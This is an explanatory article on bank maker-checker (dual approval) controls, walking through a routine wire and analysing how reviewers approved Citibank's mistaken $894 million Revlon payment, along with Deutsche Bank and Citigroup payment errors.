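# Maker-checker failures in bank payment operations

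## How a bank payment is entered, checked and released

Under a bank's maker-checker rule, one person, the maker, enters a payment into the bank's system, and a different person, the checker, must review and agree to it before the bank sends it. Software can be the maker when it prepares payments from stored records. For larger or riskier payments, a bank may add an approver, a third person who gives final consent after the checker. The checker and the approver are both reviewers. Bankers call the two-person rule dual approval or "four-eye" review, and the three-person rule triple approval or "six-eye" review.

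Bank supervisors expect banks to use some form of the maker-checker rule, but very large mistakes have got past it. In 2020, all three people required by Citibank's procedure approved a mistaken $894 million payment to Revlon's lenders. Such errors are easier to follow once the steps of a routine payment are clear.

### One wire of $10,000

Suppose a joinery firm owes $10,000 to a timber merchant who uses a different bank, and the firm asks its own bank to send a wire, an electronic order that moves money from one bank to another. Software generally carries large-value payments from end to end with little or no manual work, according to *Payment Systems* (2021), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that supervises national banks. Maker-checker matters most for payments that somebody still types in, such as this wire.

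The firm's finance manager fills in a request form with the amount, the merchant's name and account number, the merchant's bank and the date. A clerk at the firm's bank must then confirm that the request comes from the firm. Training slides from Macha (2024), a payments association, list the usual methods: a callback to the customer, a comparison of signatures, a PIN or a password. The clerk also needs to know who may give orders on the firm's behalf. For this reason, *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures*, a set of US examination procedures for wholesale payments, directs examiners to find out whether the bank keeps authorization lists from its customers. The clerk does not usually see the timber merchant's invoice, so the bank is unlikely to notice if the firm has asked for the wrong amount.

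The maker copies the form into the payment screen. She has both in front of her, and she is the last person who cannot do her job without the form. Either before or after she saves the entry, the bank verifies that the firm has $10,000 or enough credit. (The OCC's name for this funds check is "approval", which is confusing, since it has nothing to do with a colleague's consent.)

The checker then opens the saved entry under his own login. If he has the form beside the screen, he can compare them field by field. Otherwise he can judge only whether the entry looks plausible, and a payment of $100,000 to a timber merchant may look about as plausible as one of $10,000. If the amount also requires an approver, the approver might well see that same screen with two colleagues' names already on it.

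Once the checker approves the payment, the bank's software releases it by sending a message to the operator of a payment system. In the United States the system is usually Fedwire, run by the Federal Reserve Banks, or CHIPS, run by a company that large commercial banks own. A bank may also send its order over SWIFT, a messaging network that carries instructions but not money, to a correspondent bank that makes the payment for it. If the wire goes by Fedwire, the Federal Reserve settles it by moving $10,000 from the sending bank's account to the account of the merchant's bank, which then credits the merchant. The operator and the merchant's bank work from the message and never see the form.

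The last step is reconciliation, in which staff compare the payments the bank expected with those it made. Any discrepancy is called a cash break. Examiners want people other than the maker and the reviewers to do this work. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a module its examiners use to review US banks' wire operations, adds that reconciliation should draw on independent sources of information.

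If the maker types $100,000 instead of $10,000 and the checker misses it, the bank's payment record and the statement of its account at the Federal Reserve will both show $100,000. The $90,000 break appears only when somebody compares them with a figure that did not come from the maker's entry, such as the amount on the form or in the firm's own books. Reconciliation therefore finds the wrong payment only after the money has gone.

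### Inside and outside the bank, gross and net

A bank can also record a movement of money on its books while the cash stays in the bank. Staff do this with a wash account, which is one of the internal accounts a bank keeps for itself in addition to its customers' accounts. If someone credits $10,000 to a wash account by mistake, a colleague can reverse it with another entry. The timber merchant's account is external, meaning that it is held at another bank, and the sending bank cannot post entries there. On the entry screen, a payment to an external account may differ from one to a wash account by only an account number or a ticked box.

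A maker can also enter the gross amount when only the net amount is due. Suppose the joinery firm owes the merchant $10,000, and the merchant owes the firm $7,000 for shelving. If the two businesses have agreed to settle net, the firm should pay only the $3,000 difference. A maker who enters the gross $10,000 overpays by $7,000, even though the amount matches a real invoice and the payee is correct. Between financial firms that trade with each other all day, the gross amounts can be many times the net amount.

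Payment systems can settle gross or net. Fedwire settles gross, handling each transfer separately as it arrives. The OCC teaches its examiners that CHIPS settles net: at the close of business, the operator adds up what each bank has sent and received, and each bank pays or collects the difference.

A Fedwire transfer is final and irrevocable as soon as the Federal Reserve makes it. On CHIPS, a bank cannot rescind a transfer once it has entered it, even though settlement is still hours away. Finality is meant to protect the receiving side. On Fedwire, the merchant's bank can let the merchant spend the money at once because there is no risk that the sending bank will fail to pay. The disadvantage is that the sending bank cannot simply take back money sent by mistake. It can ask for the money, and the law determines whether the merchant has to return it.

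The network won't reject a payment because the amount is unusual, either. Fedwire accepts single payments from $1 to $999,999,999.99, according to the FDIC, so it would accept a $10,000 wire entered with three extra zeros. The funds check would probably stop that payment if the customer were a small joinery firm, but it would be a much weaker obstacle if the bank were paying out of its own money.

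### What the rule is for

A dishonest clerk who can both enter and release a wire can steal alone, but under maker-checker he needs an accomplice or a second login. Examiners using the FDIC module therefore look for separation among those who enter payments, those who approve them, and those who grant access to the system, because a person who can issue logins can create a second one and approve his own payments. Examiners also check the list of users to see that nobody who may send wires holds two sets of credentials and that nobody on it has left the bank. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards, recommends in its guidelines on operational risk that employees be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. Frauds that need daily attention are often discovered while the person running them is away.

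Supervisors also expect the rule to catch honest mistakes. The *FedLine Booklet* (2003), from the FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators, gave guidance on the software that banks then used to reach the Federal Reserve. It called for controls over who could create, verify and send transfers, partly to guard against "inadvertent errors or omissions". The OCC links dual controls to accurate processing as well as to preventing fraud, and lists a lack of them among the causes of errors in automated clearing house payments, the batch transfers that banks use for things like payroll.

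Preventing theft and catching mistakes require different things of the checker. Knowing that someone will look at the payment may be enough to deter a thief, and according to the OCC's handbook, the perception of detection is itself a good deterrent. A maker who has typed the wrong amount believes it is right, so the prospect of a check doesn't stop her. The checker helps prevent theft just by being a separate person who is hard to recruit, but he helps against error only if he notices it. A bank can therefore separate its staff exactly as examiners wish and still get much less protection from mistakes than from fraud.

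Principle 26 of the Basel Committee's Core Principles is the leading international statement of the maker-checker rule. The version in force since 25 April 2024 requires supervisors to determine that a bank separates the functions of committing the bank, paying away its funds and accounting for its assets and liabilities. It also requires "checks and balances (or 'four-eyes principle')", a term it uses for segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures alike. The idea is not new; the principle cites the Committee's 1998 framework for internal control as a reference document.

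The Core Principles are a Basel standard for all banks in all jurisdictions, and assessors use them to judge how well a country supervises its banks. They bind a bank through its own country's rules, some of which follow the Basel wording closely. For example, the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* requires banks' controls to address, at a minimum, a nearly identical four-eyes list.

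The Committee's guidelines rank below its standards, which they supplement, and the Committee does not monitor whether countries adopt them. But the guidelines do define dual control, as a process in which two or more separate entities, "usually persons", act together to protect a sensitive function. They warn that conflicting duties without such a control may lead to the concealment of losses and errors. This warning concerns dishonest people hiding problems, and errors that nobody has noticed get less attention. Another chapter, the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), makes internal auditors responsible for evaluating whether a bank's controls are effective.

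In the United States, the OCC issued its current handbook on 21 October 2021, replacing a March 1990 booklet and other documents. Under the handbook, internal controls for payment systems "should include dual controls and segregation of duties". The FDIC's module, dated April 2024, lets examiners choose the procedures that suit the bank they are examining. Both documents are instructions to examiners, and a bank that ignores them risks a bad examination.

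The FDIC module covers in some detail dollar limits for the staff who enter or approve payments, restrictions by time of day and by country, and procedures for new beneficiaries. Neither the module nor Principle 26 names an amount above which a third person must consent, or lists which items the second person should check against each other, so banks have to work these out for themselves.

### What a reviewer's consent can establish

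When the checker consents to the $10,000 wire, he might be vouching for any of three things.

The checker might be confirming that the finance manager is authorized to give orders for the firm and that the maker is authorized to enter a payment of this size. The evidence is a list of names, a callback, a login and a dollar limit. A signature works well for confirming authority, as does software that prevents the maker from releasing her own entry.

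A checker may be confirming that the entry matches the instruction. To do that, he needs the form and the screen, and enough time to read both. FDIC guidance for examiners on electronic funds transfers mentions wire request forms and controls over source documents. These matter because a checker without a reliable original has nothing to compare the entry with.

The last thing a checker could verify is the entry's effect, meaning whether the system will do what the customer wanted when the bank releases it. The checker can't tell this from the form or the list of names, because it depends on how the software handles what the maker typed. That includes the software's defaults (what it does unless the user changes a setting), the accounts it will debit and credit, and any other payments it will send along with this one. The FDIC module touches on this by having examiners confirm that changes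 to wire configurations and process flows go through formal review. But that review takes place when someone changes the system, so it doesn't help a checker who is reviewing a particular payment.

A checker can approve ordinary wires without thinking about their effect and almost never be wrong, because one entry produces one message and one transfer, and the software has done this thousands of times. Problems start when a request is slightly unusual.

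Suppose the joinery firm wants the timber merchant paid on Friday, after the wood has arrived, so the form gives Friday's date. The maker enters Friday in a field labelled "value date". In this software, that field only sets the date from which the bank calculates interest. The release date is on another tab and defaults to today, which is Tuesday. The finance manager is on the list, and the callback raised no problems. The checker compares the form with the screen and finds the same name, account number, $10,000 amount and Friday date. He sees no reason to refuse, so he consents, and the money leaves on Tuesday with every signature valid. An approver who looked at the same form and screen would also have let it through.

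## Citibank's $894 million payment to Revlon's lenders

On the evening of 11 August 2020, Citibank staff meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company. They also sent about $894 million of Citibank's own money, enough to pay off a loan that still had three years to run. A maker, a checker and an approver had all approved the transaction, and nobody had typed a wrong amount or payee. All three mistakenly believed, for the same reason, that the $894 million would stay inside the bank.

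Several of the lenders' managers refused to return the money, and Citibank sued them. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in New York held a trial in December 2020. He could reconstruct the payment almost minute by minute from emails, chats and testimony, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts. In *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the Second Circuit repeated his findings nearly word for word but vacated his ruling that the lenders could keep the money.

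### What Revlon wanted paid

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a large group of lenders. Citibank was the lenders' administrative agent, so it collected interest and principal from Revlon and passed them on. By August 2020 Revlon still owed about $894 million of principal, due in September 2023. Investors doubted that most of it would be repaid, and the debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

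Five of the lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were moving from the 2016 loan into a newer Revlon loan, an exchange bankers call a roll-up. The borrower pays the departing lenders the interest that has built up to that day but no principal in cash, because they receive notes for the new loan instead.

Revlon owed interest that day only to the Angelo Gordon lenders, but for administrative convenience it decided to pay every lender on the loan the interest accrued since 29 May. It sent Citibank a letter of direction and the money for the interest. Citibank was supposed to send about $7.8 million to 315 lenders and move the principal only on its own books.

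### Why the loan had to be entered as repaid

Citibank processed its loans in a program called Flexcube. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to carry out the roll-up there was to enter it as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan.

Suppose ten lenders each hold $10 of a $100 loan, and one of them leaves. If staff enter a full repayment, the software pays interest to date to all ten lenders and closes the loan. Staff can then rebuild it with nine lenders and $90. Nobody has actually repaid the $100, but staff must record it somewhere after closing the old loan and before opening the new one, so they post it to a wash account and none of it leaves the bank.

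For Revlon, the amount to post to the wash account was about $894 million. This was reasonable bookkeeping, but it made the entry for a $7.8 million interest payment look almost the same as an entry for actually repaying the entire loan. The entries differed in where the principal went, which the maker had to set by hand.

*When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, a note by the law firm Cadwalader, explains that Flexcube automatically released any payment as an external wire unless the user overrode the default. This saved work because the vast majority of Flexcube payments went to third parties, but on a roll-up an incomplete override would send the principal out of the bank.

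To override the default, the maker used a menu of boxes, each with a field for an account number. Citibank's internal Fund Sighting Manual said that to keep principal from going out, "ALL of the below field[s] must be set to the wash account", and listed FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The maker had to tick all three boxes and enter the wash account's number for each.

All three people who handled the Revlon payment thought that setting PRINCIPAL was enough to redirect the principal. The mistake is understandable, since the box's name matched the task and there is little in the labels FRONT and FUND to suggest that those boxes also determine where the principal goes.

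Another law firm's commentary, Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, describes a screenshot of the entry, which the court included in its decision. Under the option to overwrite the default settlement instruction, PRINCIPAL was set to an internal ledger account, and FRONT and FUND were unselected. The entry would have looked correct to anyone who believed that PRINCIPAL controlled the principal.

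### From the instruction to the release

Citibank's Asset-Based Transitional Finance team handled the payment. The maker was Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, and the checker was his team manager, Arokia Raj. Both were employees of Wipro, an Indian company, but worked only on Citibank's business and had Citibank email addresses. The approver was Vincent Fratta, a Citibank senior manager in Delaware. He oversaw six Citi employees and nine from Wipro, according to trial coverage by the trade news site Banking Dive.

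At about 4 p.m., the team learned that the roll-up would close that day or the next. The team was to "pay the Principal to the Wash Account" when it processed the interest. Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4:54 p.m., and the team received the instruction to proceed. The checker told the maker to start.

Between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m., the maker set up the transaction in Flexcube. He ticked PRINCIPAL, entered the wash account and left the other two boxes unticked.

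At about 5:30, while that work was still under way, the team sent the lenders' custodians, administrators and trustees a notice for each lender. Citibank called these notices Calculation Statements. Each one announced a payment of interim interest from 29 May to 11 August and gave the rate, the number of days and the total due to that lender, but did not mention principal.

At 5:45 the maker emailed the checker for approval and described the transaction as "Princip[al] to Wash A[ccount] & Interest to DDA". (A DDA is a demand deposit account, from which the holder can withdraw money at any time.) The checker reviewed the entry, agreed with it and wrote to the approver, "Principal set to Wash and Interest Notice released to Investors." The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

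The checker then took the final steps in Flexcube, and a warning that Citibank's staff called a "stop sign" appeared on his screen. It read "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank", followed by a prompt to confirm that he wanted to continue.

The checker wanted funds to leave the bank because the lenders were waiting for their interest. The warning didn't give an amount or specify whether the funds were interest, principal or both, so its wording fitted what he expected whether or not the principal had been correctly redirected. He clicked "YES". If the warning had shown a total of about $902 million, he could have compared it with the $7.8 million he expected.

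The stop sign also appeared too late to help the approver, who had already approved the payment by email. The checker alone had to decide whether to continue.

Shortly after 6 p.m. the checker confirmed to the team, "Principal set to wash and Interest paid to investors with Invoice." Both reviews and the release had taken just over 15 minutes. The reviewers would probably have reached the same conclusion if they had looked at the same screen for longer, though time pressure may have played some part.

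At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker the supporting documents, as the procedure required. The package contained the approval emails, a record of the interest money from Revlon, and Flexcube screenshots of the completed payments. Under the heading "Amount Paid", the screenshots showed $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal. The maker saw nothing wrong because he believed the second figure was principal paid to the wash account.

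By then, each of the 315 lenders had received its share of $893,944,008.52 in principal as well as its interest, and every total matched to the penny what that lender had outstanding on the loan. Cadwalader points out that the Angelo Gordon lenders, who were supposed to receive notes in a new loan, also got their principal in cash. One lender was notified of a payment of $29,544.59 but received $3,411,436.99, about 115 times as much.

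### What the emails told the reviewers

Four of the messages that evening asked for consent, gave it or reported the outcome. Each contained a slightly different version of the same sentence, which traces back to the 4 p.m. instruction to pay the principal to the wash account.

The maker repeated the instruction when he asked for approval. The checker's version, "Principal set to Wash", described an on-screen setting and was true of one of the three fields. The approver then wrote that the principal "is going to wash", which was a false prediction about what Flexcube would do. No one had learned anything new between the two emails.

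After the release, the checker again wrote that the principal was "set to wash". He based this only on his earlier belief and didn't look at the outgoing wires until the next morning. Because the message reported a finished payment, a reader would naturally take it as confirmation that the principal had stayed in the bank.

None of the emails gave the total that would leave the bank or mentioned FRONT, FUND or the manual. Only a reader who knew the rule about the three fields would have had reason to question the emails and ask whether the maker had also set FRONT and FUND.

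The reviewers saw an entry that matched the instruction to send the principal to the wash account, because the PRINCIPAL field on the screen was set to that account. But like the checker who approved the timber merchant's Friday payment, they hadn't established what the software would do with the entry.

This was a common-cause error, in which several people make the same mistake because they share a false belief, a source or a screen. On 11 August the Citibank reviewers shared the maker's false belief and relied on the same entry, so they saw what they expected to see. Three people are better protection than one against a slip such as a mistyped digit, because a colleague is unlikely to expect the same wrong digit.

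### The next morning

At about 9 a.m. on 12 August, the checker opened Citibank's "cash break manager" to reconcile the previous day's transactions, which was part of his regular job. Examiners prefer that someone other than the checker do this, because a bad payment is then harder to hide, though the checker did not try to hide this one.

He found surprisingly large breaks and soon realised that amounts equal to the outstanding principal had gone to the lenders. At 9:37 he wrote to the approver that the principal "was set to wash" but that "it looks like funds ha[ve] gone out". He asked whether to raise the problem with the technology staff.

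Fratta replied "Oh my" in a chat at 9:51 and, according to Banking Dive, asked whether the wires had gone to one lender or all of them and how large the overpayment was. At 9:52 he told his supervisor, Vincent Farrell, head of North American loan operations, about the error. A few minutes later he confirmed that the principal was "out the door". Banking Dive dates the chat to the day of the payment, but the court's timeline places the discovery on the following morning.

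Fratta first attributed the error to a technical fault. At 10:26 he wrote to Citibank's technology support group that, based on the screens, the team had expected the principal to go to the wash account. He included screenshots as evidence that the wash account was present and the "boxes checked appropriately". He then forwarded the message to his own team under the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work", and warned that Flexcube would send their payments out of the bank. If there had been a fault, the warning would have been appropriate, because the next roll-up would also have sent principal out of the bank.

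At 10:46 the maker also wrote to technical support and attached screenshots of the options he had selected. Both men had now sent support staff pictures of the faulty entry as proof that it was right. They knew by then that hundreds of millions of dollars had left the bank and had every reason to look hard at the screen, but they still saw nothing wrong with the entry. This is perhaps the best evidence in the case that a fourth reviewer with the same understanding of Flexcube would have approved the payment too.

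During the day, Fratta learned that Flexcube had worked as designed and that the two unselected fields had caused the error. At 1:53 p.m. he told the colleagues who dealt with the Revlon loan that there had been a processing error and that Citibank would ask the lenders to return the principal. He later told the court that he had come to accept that this was human error and that he was "one of the humans responsible".

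Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., nearly five hours after the checker's first email and about twenty hours after the wires. In the first batch, Citibank told the lenders that it had released their share of the principal "erroneously" and asked them to return it. A second batch followed at about 6 p.m. and a third the next day. A few days later, Citibank sent firmer letters stating that the money belonged to the bank and that the recipients were legally required to return it.

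Many of the lenders were already in dispute with Revlon and Citibank over a refinancing in May that, in their view, had stripped the 2016 loan of valuable collateral. UMB Bank sued both companies on their behalf at 2:06 p.m., about twenty minutes before Citibank sent the first recall notices. Managers for roughly 200 lenders returned about $385 million, but ten managers, representing 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

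In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for deficiencies in risk management, data governance and internal controls. These deficiencies ran across the whole bank, so the fine was not for the Revlon payment alone, though Banking Dive suggested that the payment may have contributed.

### What people could have noticed on the evening of 11 August

There were several signs of the error before the cash breaks appeared, but they were in different places, and some became available only after the payment was released.

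| Evidence | Who had access to it | When | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual's instruction, compared with the two unselected fields | The maker and both reviewers | Before release | Flexcube would wire out the principal |
| Revlon's deposit, which was for interest only | The loan operations team | 4:54 p.m. | Only about $7.8 million should leave the bank |
| The Calculation Statements | The team that prepared them, and the lenders' agents | About 5:30 p.m. | The correct payment for each lender |
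| The stop-sign warning | The checker | At release | Some money was about to leave, but not how much |
| The "Amount Paid" screenshots | The maker, then the checker | 6:53 p.m. | Flexcube had recorded $894 million of principal as paid |
| The wires themselves, compared with the notices | The lenders' administrators and custodians | Once the wires arrived | Citibank had paid principal without announcing it |

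Before the release, the staff could have learned only from the manual that the entry was wrong. They had a very good idea of what the total should be from the deposit and the notices, but the warning did not show the total that Flexcube was about to wire. If it had, the checker could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about FRONT and FUND.

At 6:53 p.m., the same package showed about $7.8 million coming in from Revlon and $894 million under "Amount Paid." The maker saw no conflict because he expected a large book entry to the wash account, and "Amount Paid" could describe either a book entry or a wire. To tell which it was, he or the checker would have had to trace the $894 million to the account that received it. The money would already have been gone, but Citibank could have started asking for it back that night instead of the following afternoon.

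The lenders' agents had an easier task. Early on 12 August, a fund administrator wrote to HPS, one of the investment managers, expressing surprise at a full repayment of principal that Citibank's notice had not indicated. The administrator knew nothing about wash accounts or the boxes in Flexcube, but could see the discrepancy by comparing the notice with the payment.

Citibank had drafted that notice, and its own staff could have made the same comparison. The bank calculated the amount due to each lender in one step and sent the wires in another, and nobody was required to reconcile the two until the next morning. Adding up the interest in the notices would have given a total that didn't depend on the Flexcube payment entry.

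### How much blame the staff deserve

The maker and the reviewers followed Citibank's approval procedure. Three different people entered, reviewed and approved the payment in the right order, and recorded their consent in writing, before it was released. The checker found the error through the regular reconciliation and reported it within about forty minutes of starting work on the breaks. The approver told his supervisor fifteen minutes later.

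The screen also appeared to confirm their understanding. Flexcube accepted the wash account in the PRINCIPAL field and processed the transaction even though the override was incomplete. The only warning they saw was about money that was supposed to leave the bank. Afterwards, the payment record could be misread in the same way as the entry. Even a careful check of a screen may not reveal a mistake if everything on it fits the checker's misunderstanding of how the software works.

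Forrester, a research and advisory firm, takes this defence further in *Why Citi's $500M Mistake Is Really A Design Debt Interest Payment*. It argues that if three experienced employees agree on what the software will do and the software does something else, the software has a design defect, and that defect caused the human error. On this view, Judge Furman's explanation of "human error" is incomplete.

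Citibank's manual weakens that defence, because it gave the correct procedure in a single sentence, with the word "all" in capitals, and nobody followed it. The roll-up was also not a routine wire, since staff had to enter a repayment that wasn't happening and then stop most of the money from leaving. With $894 million at stake, it seems reasonable to expect at least one reviewer to have spent a few minutes checking each box against the instructions.

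Citibank's procedure required the maker, the checker and the approver to review the transaction, but it left each of them to decide whether to consult the manual. People look things up when they are unsure, and none of the three was unsure. The maker thought he knew how the boxes worked. The checker shared his understanding and saw an entry that agreed with it. The approver had a colleague's word that the principal was set to wash.

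The two explanations are compatible. The staff made a mistake by leaving the fields unselected, and the design of the screen largely explains why three people made it together. A careful new team would have sent the same wires if it also believed the PRINCIPAL box was enough, so replacing the staff or telling them to be more careful would not have been sufficient.

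## Deutsche Bank's $6 billion transfer and other errors that passed approval

In June 2015, a junior employee on Deutsche Bank's foreign exchange sales team mistakenly sent $6 billion to an American hedge fund. The bank got the money back the next day. Deutsche Bank had a four-eye rule, but no published account shows that a checker looked at the transfer, so it may differ from the Revlon payment, a huge error that a checker approved.

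Few large errors are as well documented as the Revlon payment. For most others, the evidence is a short statement from the bank and a news story based on a few unnamed sources. Even if the bank required two people to approve a payment, the fact that the money went out doesn't prove that the second person approved it.

It is safer to record four things separately for each case: whether the bank required a second approval, whether anyone gave it, what the reviewer saw, and how good the source is for each answer. If the bank's approval rule didn't cover the payment, the bank needs a wider rule. If the rule covered it but nobody gave the approval, the bank needs software that won't release a payment without one. A case is evidence of how well reviewers catch mistakes only if a reviewer looked at the payment and approved it, and even then it matters whether the reviewer could have seen the error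 in the material available.

### A gross figure instead of a net one

A bank and a hedge fund may trade with each other many times in a day. Banks typically offset these trades and send one net payment at the close, as Arnold and Martin explained in their Financial Times report on the Deutsche Bank error. The junior employee processed the gross figure instead.

A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting overpayment can be. Suppose a bank buys euros from a fund in three trades, for $300 million, $450 million and $250 million, and sells euros to the fund in three others, for $290 million, $440 million and $260 million. In dollars, the bank owes the fund $1 billion and the fund owes the bank $990 million. If they have agreed to settle net, the bank should send $10 million and the fund should send no dollars.

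An employee who processes the gross figure sends $1 billion. The fund expects net settlement and sends nothing, so the bank has overpaid by the $990 million the fund owed it. The payment is 100 times the correct amount. If the bank owes G and the fund owes a smaller amount R, the gross payment is G / (G − R) times the correct one. This ratio grows quickly as R approaches G. If the fund had owed $999 million, the payment would have been 1,000 times the correct amount.

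A checker who has only the list of what the bank owes the fund would find that the $1 billion matches it. To catch the mistake, the checker also needs the list of what the fund owes the bank, or at least a rough idea of what the bank usually pays this fund at the end of a day.

The real figures may have been somewhat like those in the example. One of Arnold and Martin's sources said the trade had "too many zeroes", and the gross figure in the example has two more zeros than the net one. Bloomberg reported that the transfer was "magnitudes" higher than the intended amount, according to The Local's *Deutsche Bank error hands client $6 billion*. None of these reports gives the intended amount, so the ratio is unknown.

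The press called the transfer a "fat finger" error, which suggests someone hit the wrong key. But the person who used the gross figure may have taken it from a genuine record and believed it was the amount due, and a colleague on the same desk could have believed so too. That would make it a common-cause error like the one at Citibank, but there isn't enough public detail to tell.

### Whether anyone approved the Deutsche Bank transfer

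Arnold and Martin described Deutsche Bank's "four eyes principle" as a requirement that another person review every trade before the bank processed it. They asked why the rule had not caught the error but did not answer the question. Deutsche Bank declined to comment.

None of the published accounts cited here shows that a second person approved the transfer, or describes what such a person would have seen. The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank accidently paid client €5.3bn* is a reprint of the Financial Times story, and International Business Times' *Deutsche Bank Mistakenly Transferred $6B To American Hedge Fund Client's Account* retells it. All of them rely on the same two people "familiar with the matter". The location is also uncertain, since the Financial Times placed the sales team in London, while Bloomberg's *Another Deutsche Bank Error Revealed* (2018) placed the employee in Frankfurt.

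The Independent added that the employee was "working unsupervised", which might suggest that nobody else was involved. Its reporter probably inferred the lack of supervision from the Financial Times story it credited, in which Arnold and Martin had written only that the employee's manager was on holiday.

The manager's holiday fits several explanations. If he usually checked payments, the bank may have released this one unchecked while he was away, or a stand-in who didn't know what the fund normally received may have approved it. The manager may also have had no part in approving payments, and his absence may have made no difference.

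The reviewers may have followed the rule as Arnold and Martin described it. The rule required them to review trades, and each trade behind the payment may have been correct. In the invented example, a checker could properly approve all six trades and the bank would still overpay by $990 million, because the employee combined them incorrectly.

The transfer is therefore good evidence that confusing gross and net amounts can produce an enormous payment, but weak evidence about the approval process. Deutsche Bank reported the incident to the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which presumably know more about it than the public does.

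### Two errors in Deutsche Bank's collateral payments

The evidence of a failed approval is slightly better for an error a year earlier. In March 2014, Deutsche Bank mistakenly sent €21 billion in collateral (security that one party to a trade gives the other) to Macquarie, an Australian bank. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the overpayment was due to human error in a collateral management system, and that a control requiring at least two people to check transactions of a certain size had failed.

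The bank required a second person to review the payment, but "failed" is ambiguous. A reviewer may have looked at the payment and approved it, or the system may never have sent it to a reviewer. The bank has confirmed the error. Seidenstuecker and Sims (2018), reporting for Reuters, quoted a source who blamed human error rather than faulty technology and said the bank had corrected it within a few hours. It is still unclear whether a second person reviewed the payment and, if so, what that person saw.

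After an internal audit, the bank built a fail-safe called the "bear trap", which put payments above a certain size under extra scrutiny. It failed in March 2018, when the bank sent €28 billion to its own account at Eurex, a derivatives clearing house, during a daily collateral adjustment. The chief executive, Christian Sewing, told shareholders that the payment had been entered in euros instead of yen. Since ¥28 billion was worth about $257 million, the payment was roughly 130 times too large.

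In 2018, Deutsche Bank accidentally transferred a sum larger than its own market value of around €24 billion. A source told Bloomberg that the bank's "bear trap", a safeguard added because of a large error of the same general kind four years earlier, should have caught the payment (*‘This Was an Operational Error.’ Deutsche Bank Accidentally Transferred $35 Billion*, 2018). The bank's spokesman said that staff had identified the error within minutes. It is unclear from these accounts whether a person approved the payment before it went, so the transfer isn't evidence for or against human reviewers.

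### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

There is much better evidence that a checker took part in an error at Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, in April 2024. Staff credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280. The Financial Times based its story on an internal account of the event and on two people who knew about it. The Irish Times ran the full text as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

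The trouble began in mid-March, when a filter that looks for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments, totalling $280, for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. (An escrow account holds money until the parties to a deal have met its conditions.) The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system and staff could not complete them normally.

Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

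The zeros do not fully explain the $81 trillion figure. Adding 15 zeros to $280 would give $280 quadrillion, more than 3,000 times as much. The error may have affected only one of the four payments, and the software may have treated some of the zeros as decimal places, but the published accounts don't include the keystrokes. The reported cause is still a plausible explanation for such a large number.

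A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error. The bank then scheduled the entry for processing at the start of business the next day. Some summaries correctly say that the error got past two employees, but only one of them was a checker, and the other was the maker.

About 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and traced it to the payment. Unlike Vincent Fratta, an approver at Citibank, this employee became involved only after the entry had taken effect. The employee could also look at the balances instead of relying on the entry screen. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

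In this case the bank did assign a checker, who approved the entry. The press reports don't say whether the checker had the original instructions for the four payments, or whether the amount appeared with commas or as an unbroken string of digits, though the internal account may describe the screen. If staff were used to seeing zeros in the field, the checker may have taken them for harmless padding and looked only for the digits of the expected amount.

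Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that two employees missing the error could point to gaps in training or alert thresholds, or to complacency. All three explanations are reasonable, but choosing between them would require knowing what the checker saw on the screen, because a trained and careful person may still misread a badly displayed number.

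The error differs from the Revlon payment because the amount on the backup screen was itself wrong. A checker who could read it needed no special knowledge, such as Flexcube's rule about the three boxes, to reject it, since no customer receives $81 trillion. The checker's failure suggests that a larger error isn't necessarily easier to catch, at least when the reviewer expects a small payment and the screen is unfamiliar.

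Citigroup said that its detective controls, which look for errors after an entry, promptly found an inputting error between two of its own ledger accounts. It also said that its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving, and that nobody could have executed a payment of that size. The bank did not confirm the dollar amount, according to *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025).

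The bank's defence is fair as far as the money is concerned, because the sum was larger than all of the bank's assets and the entry moved nothing outside the bank. But those protections would have been weaker against a smaller mistake. If the leftover zeros had turned $280 into $280,000, the balances would have looked much less strange, and the bank could certainly have paid the amount.

### Citigroup's other near misses

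The Financial Times also saw an internal report showing that Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. The newspaper defined a near miss as an incident in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the funds. That definition excludes errors that a checker sends back before processing, so all 23 had presumably passed whatever checks the bank applied beforehand.

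Citigroup's 23 near misses in two years cannot all be counted as maker-checker failures, because the Financial Times did not say how many required a second approval or how many received one. Some may have involved automated entries that nobody reviewed. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses above $1 billion were unusual across the US industry, though they had no comprehensive public figures to compare with Citigroup's.

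In another incident from the same month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth business copied a customer's account number and pasted it into the field for the dollar amount, and the bank almost moved about $6 billion. Gillespie (2025), in *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*, wrote for Bloomberg that the error made the transfer more than a thousand times too large and that the bank detected it on the next business day. His sources did not describe what any checker or approver did, so the case is a near miss but not a known approval failure.

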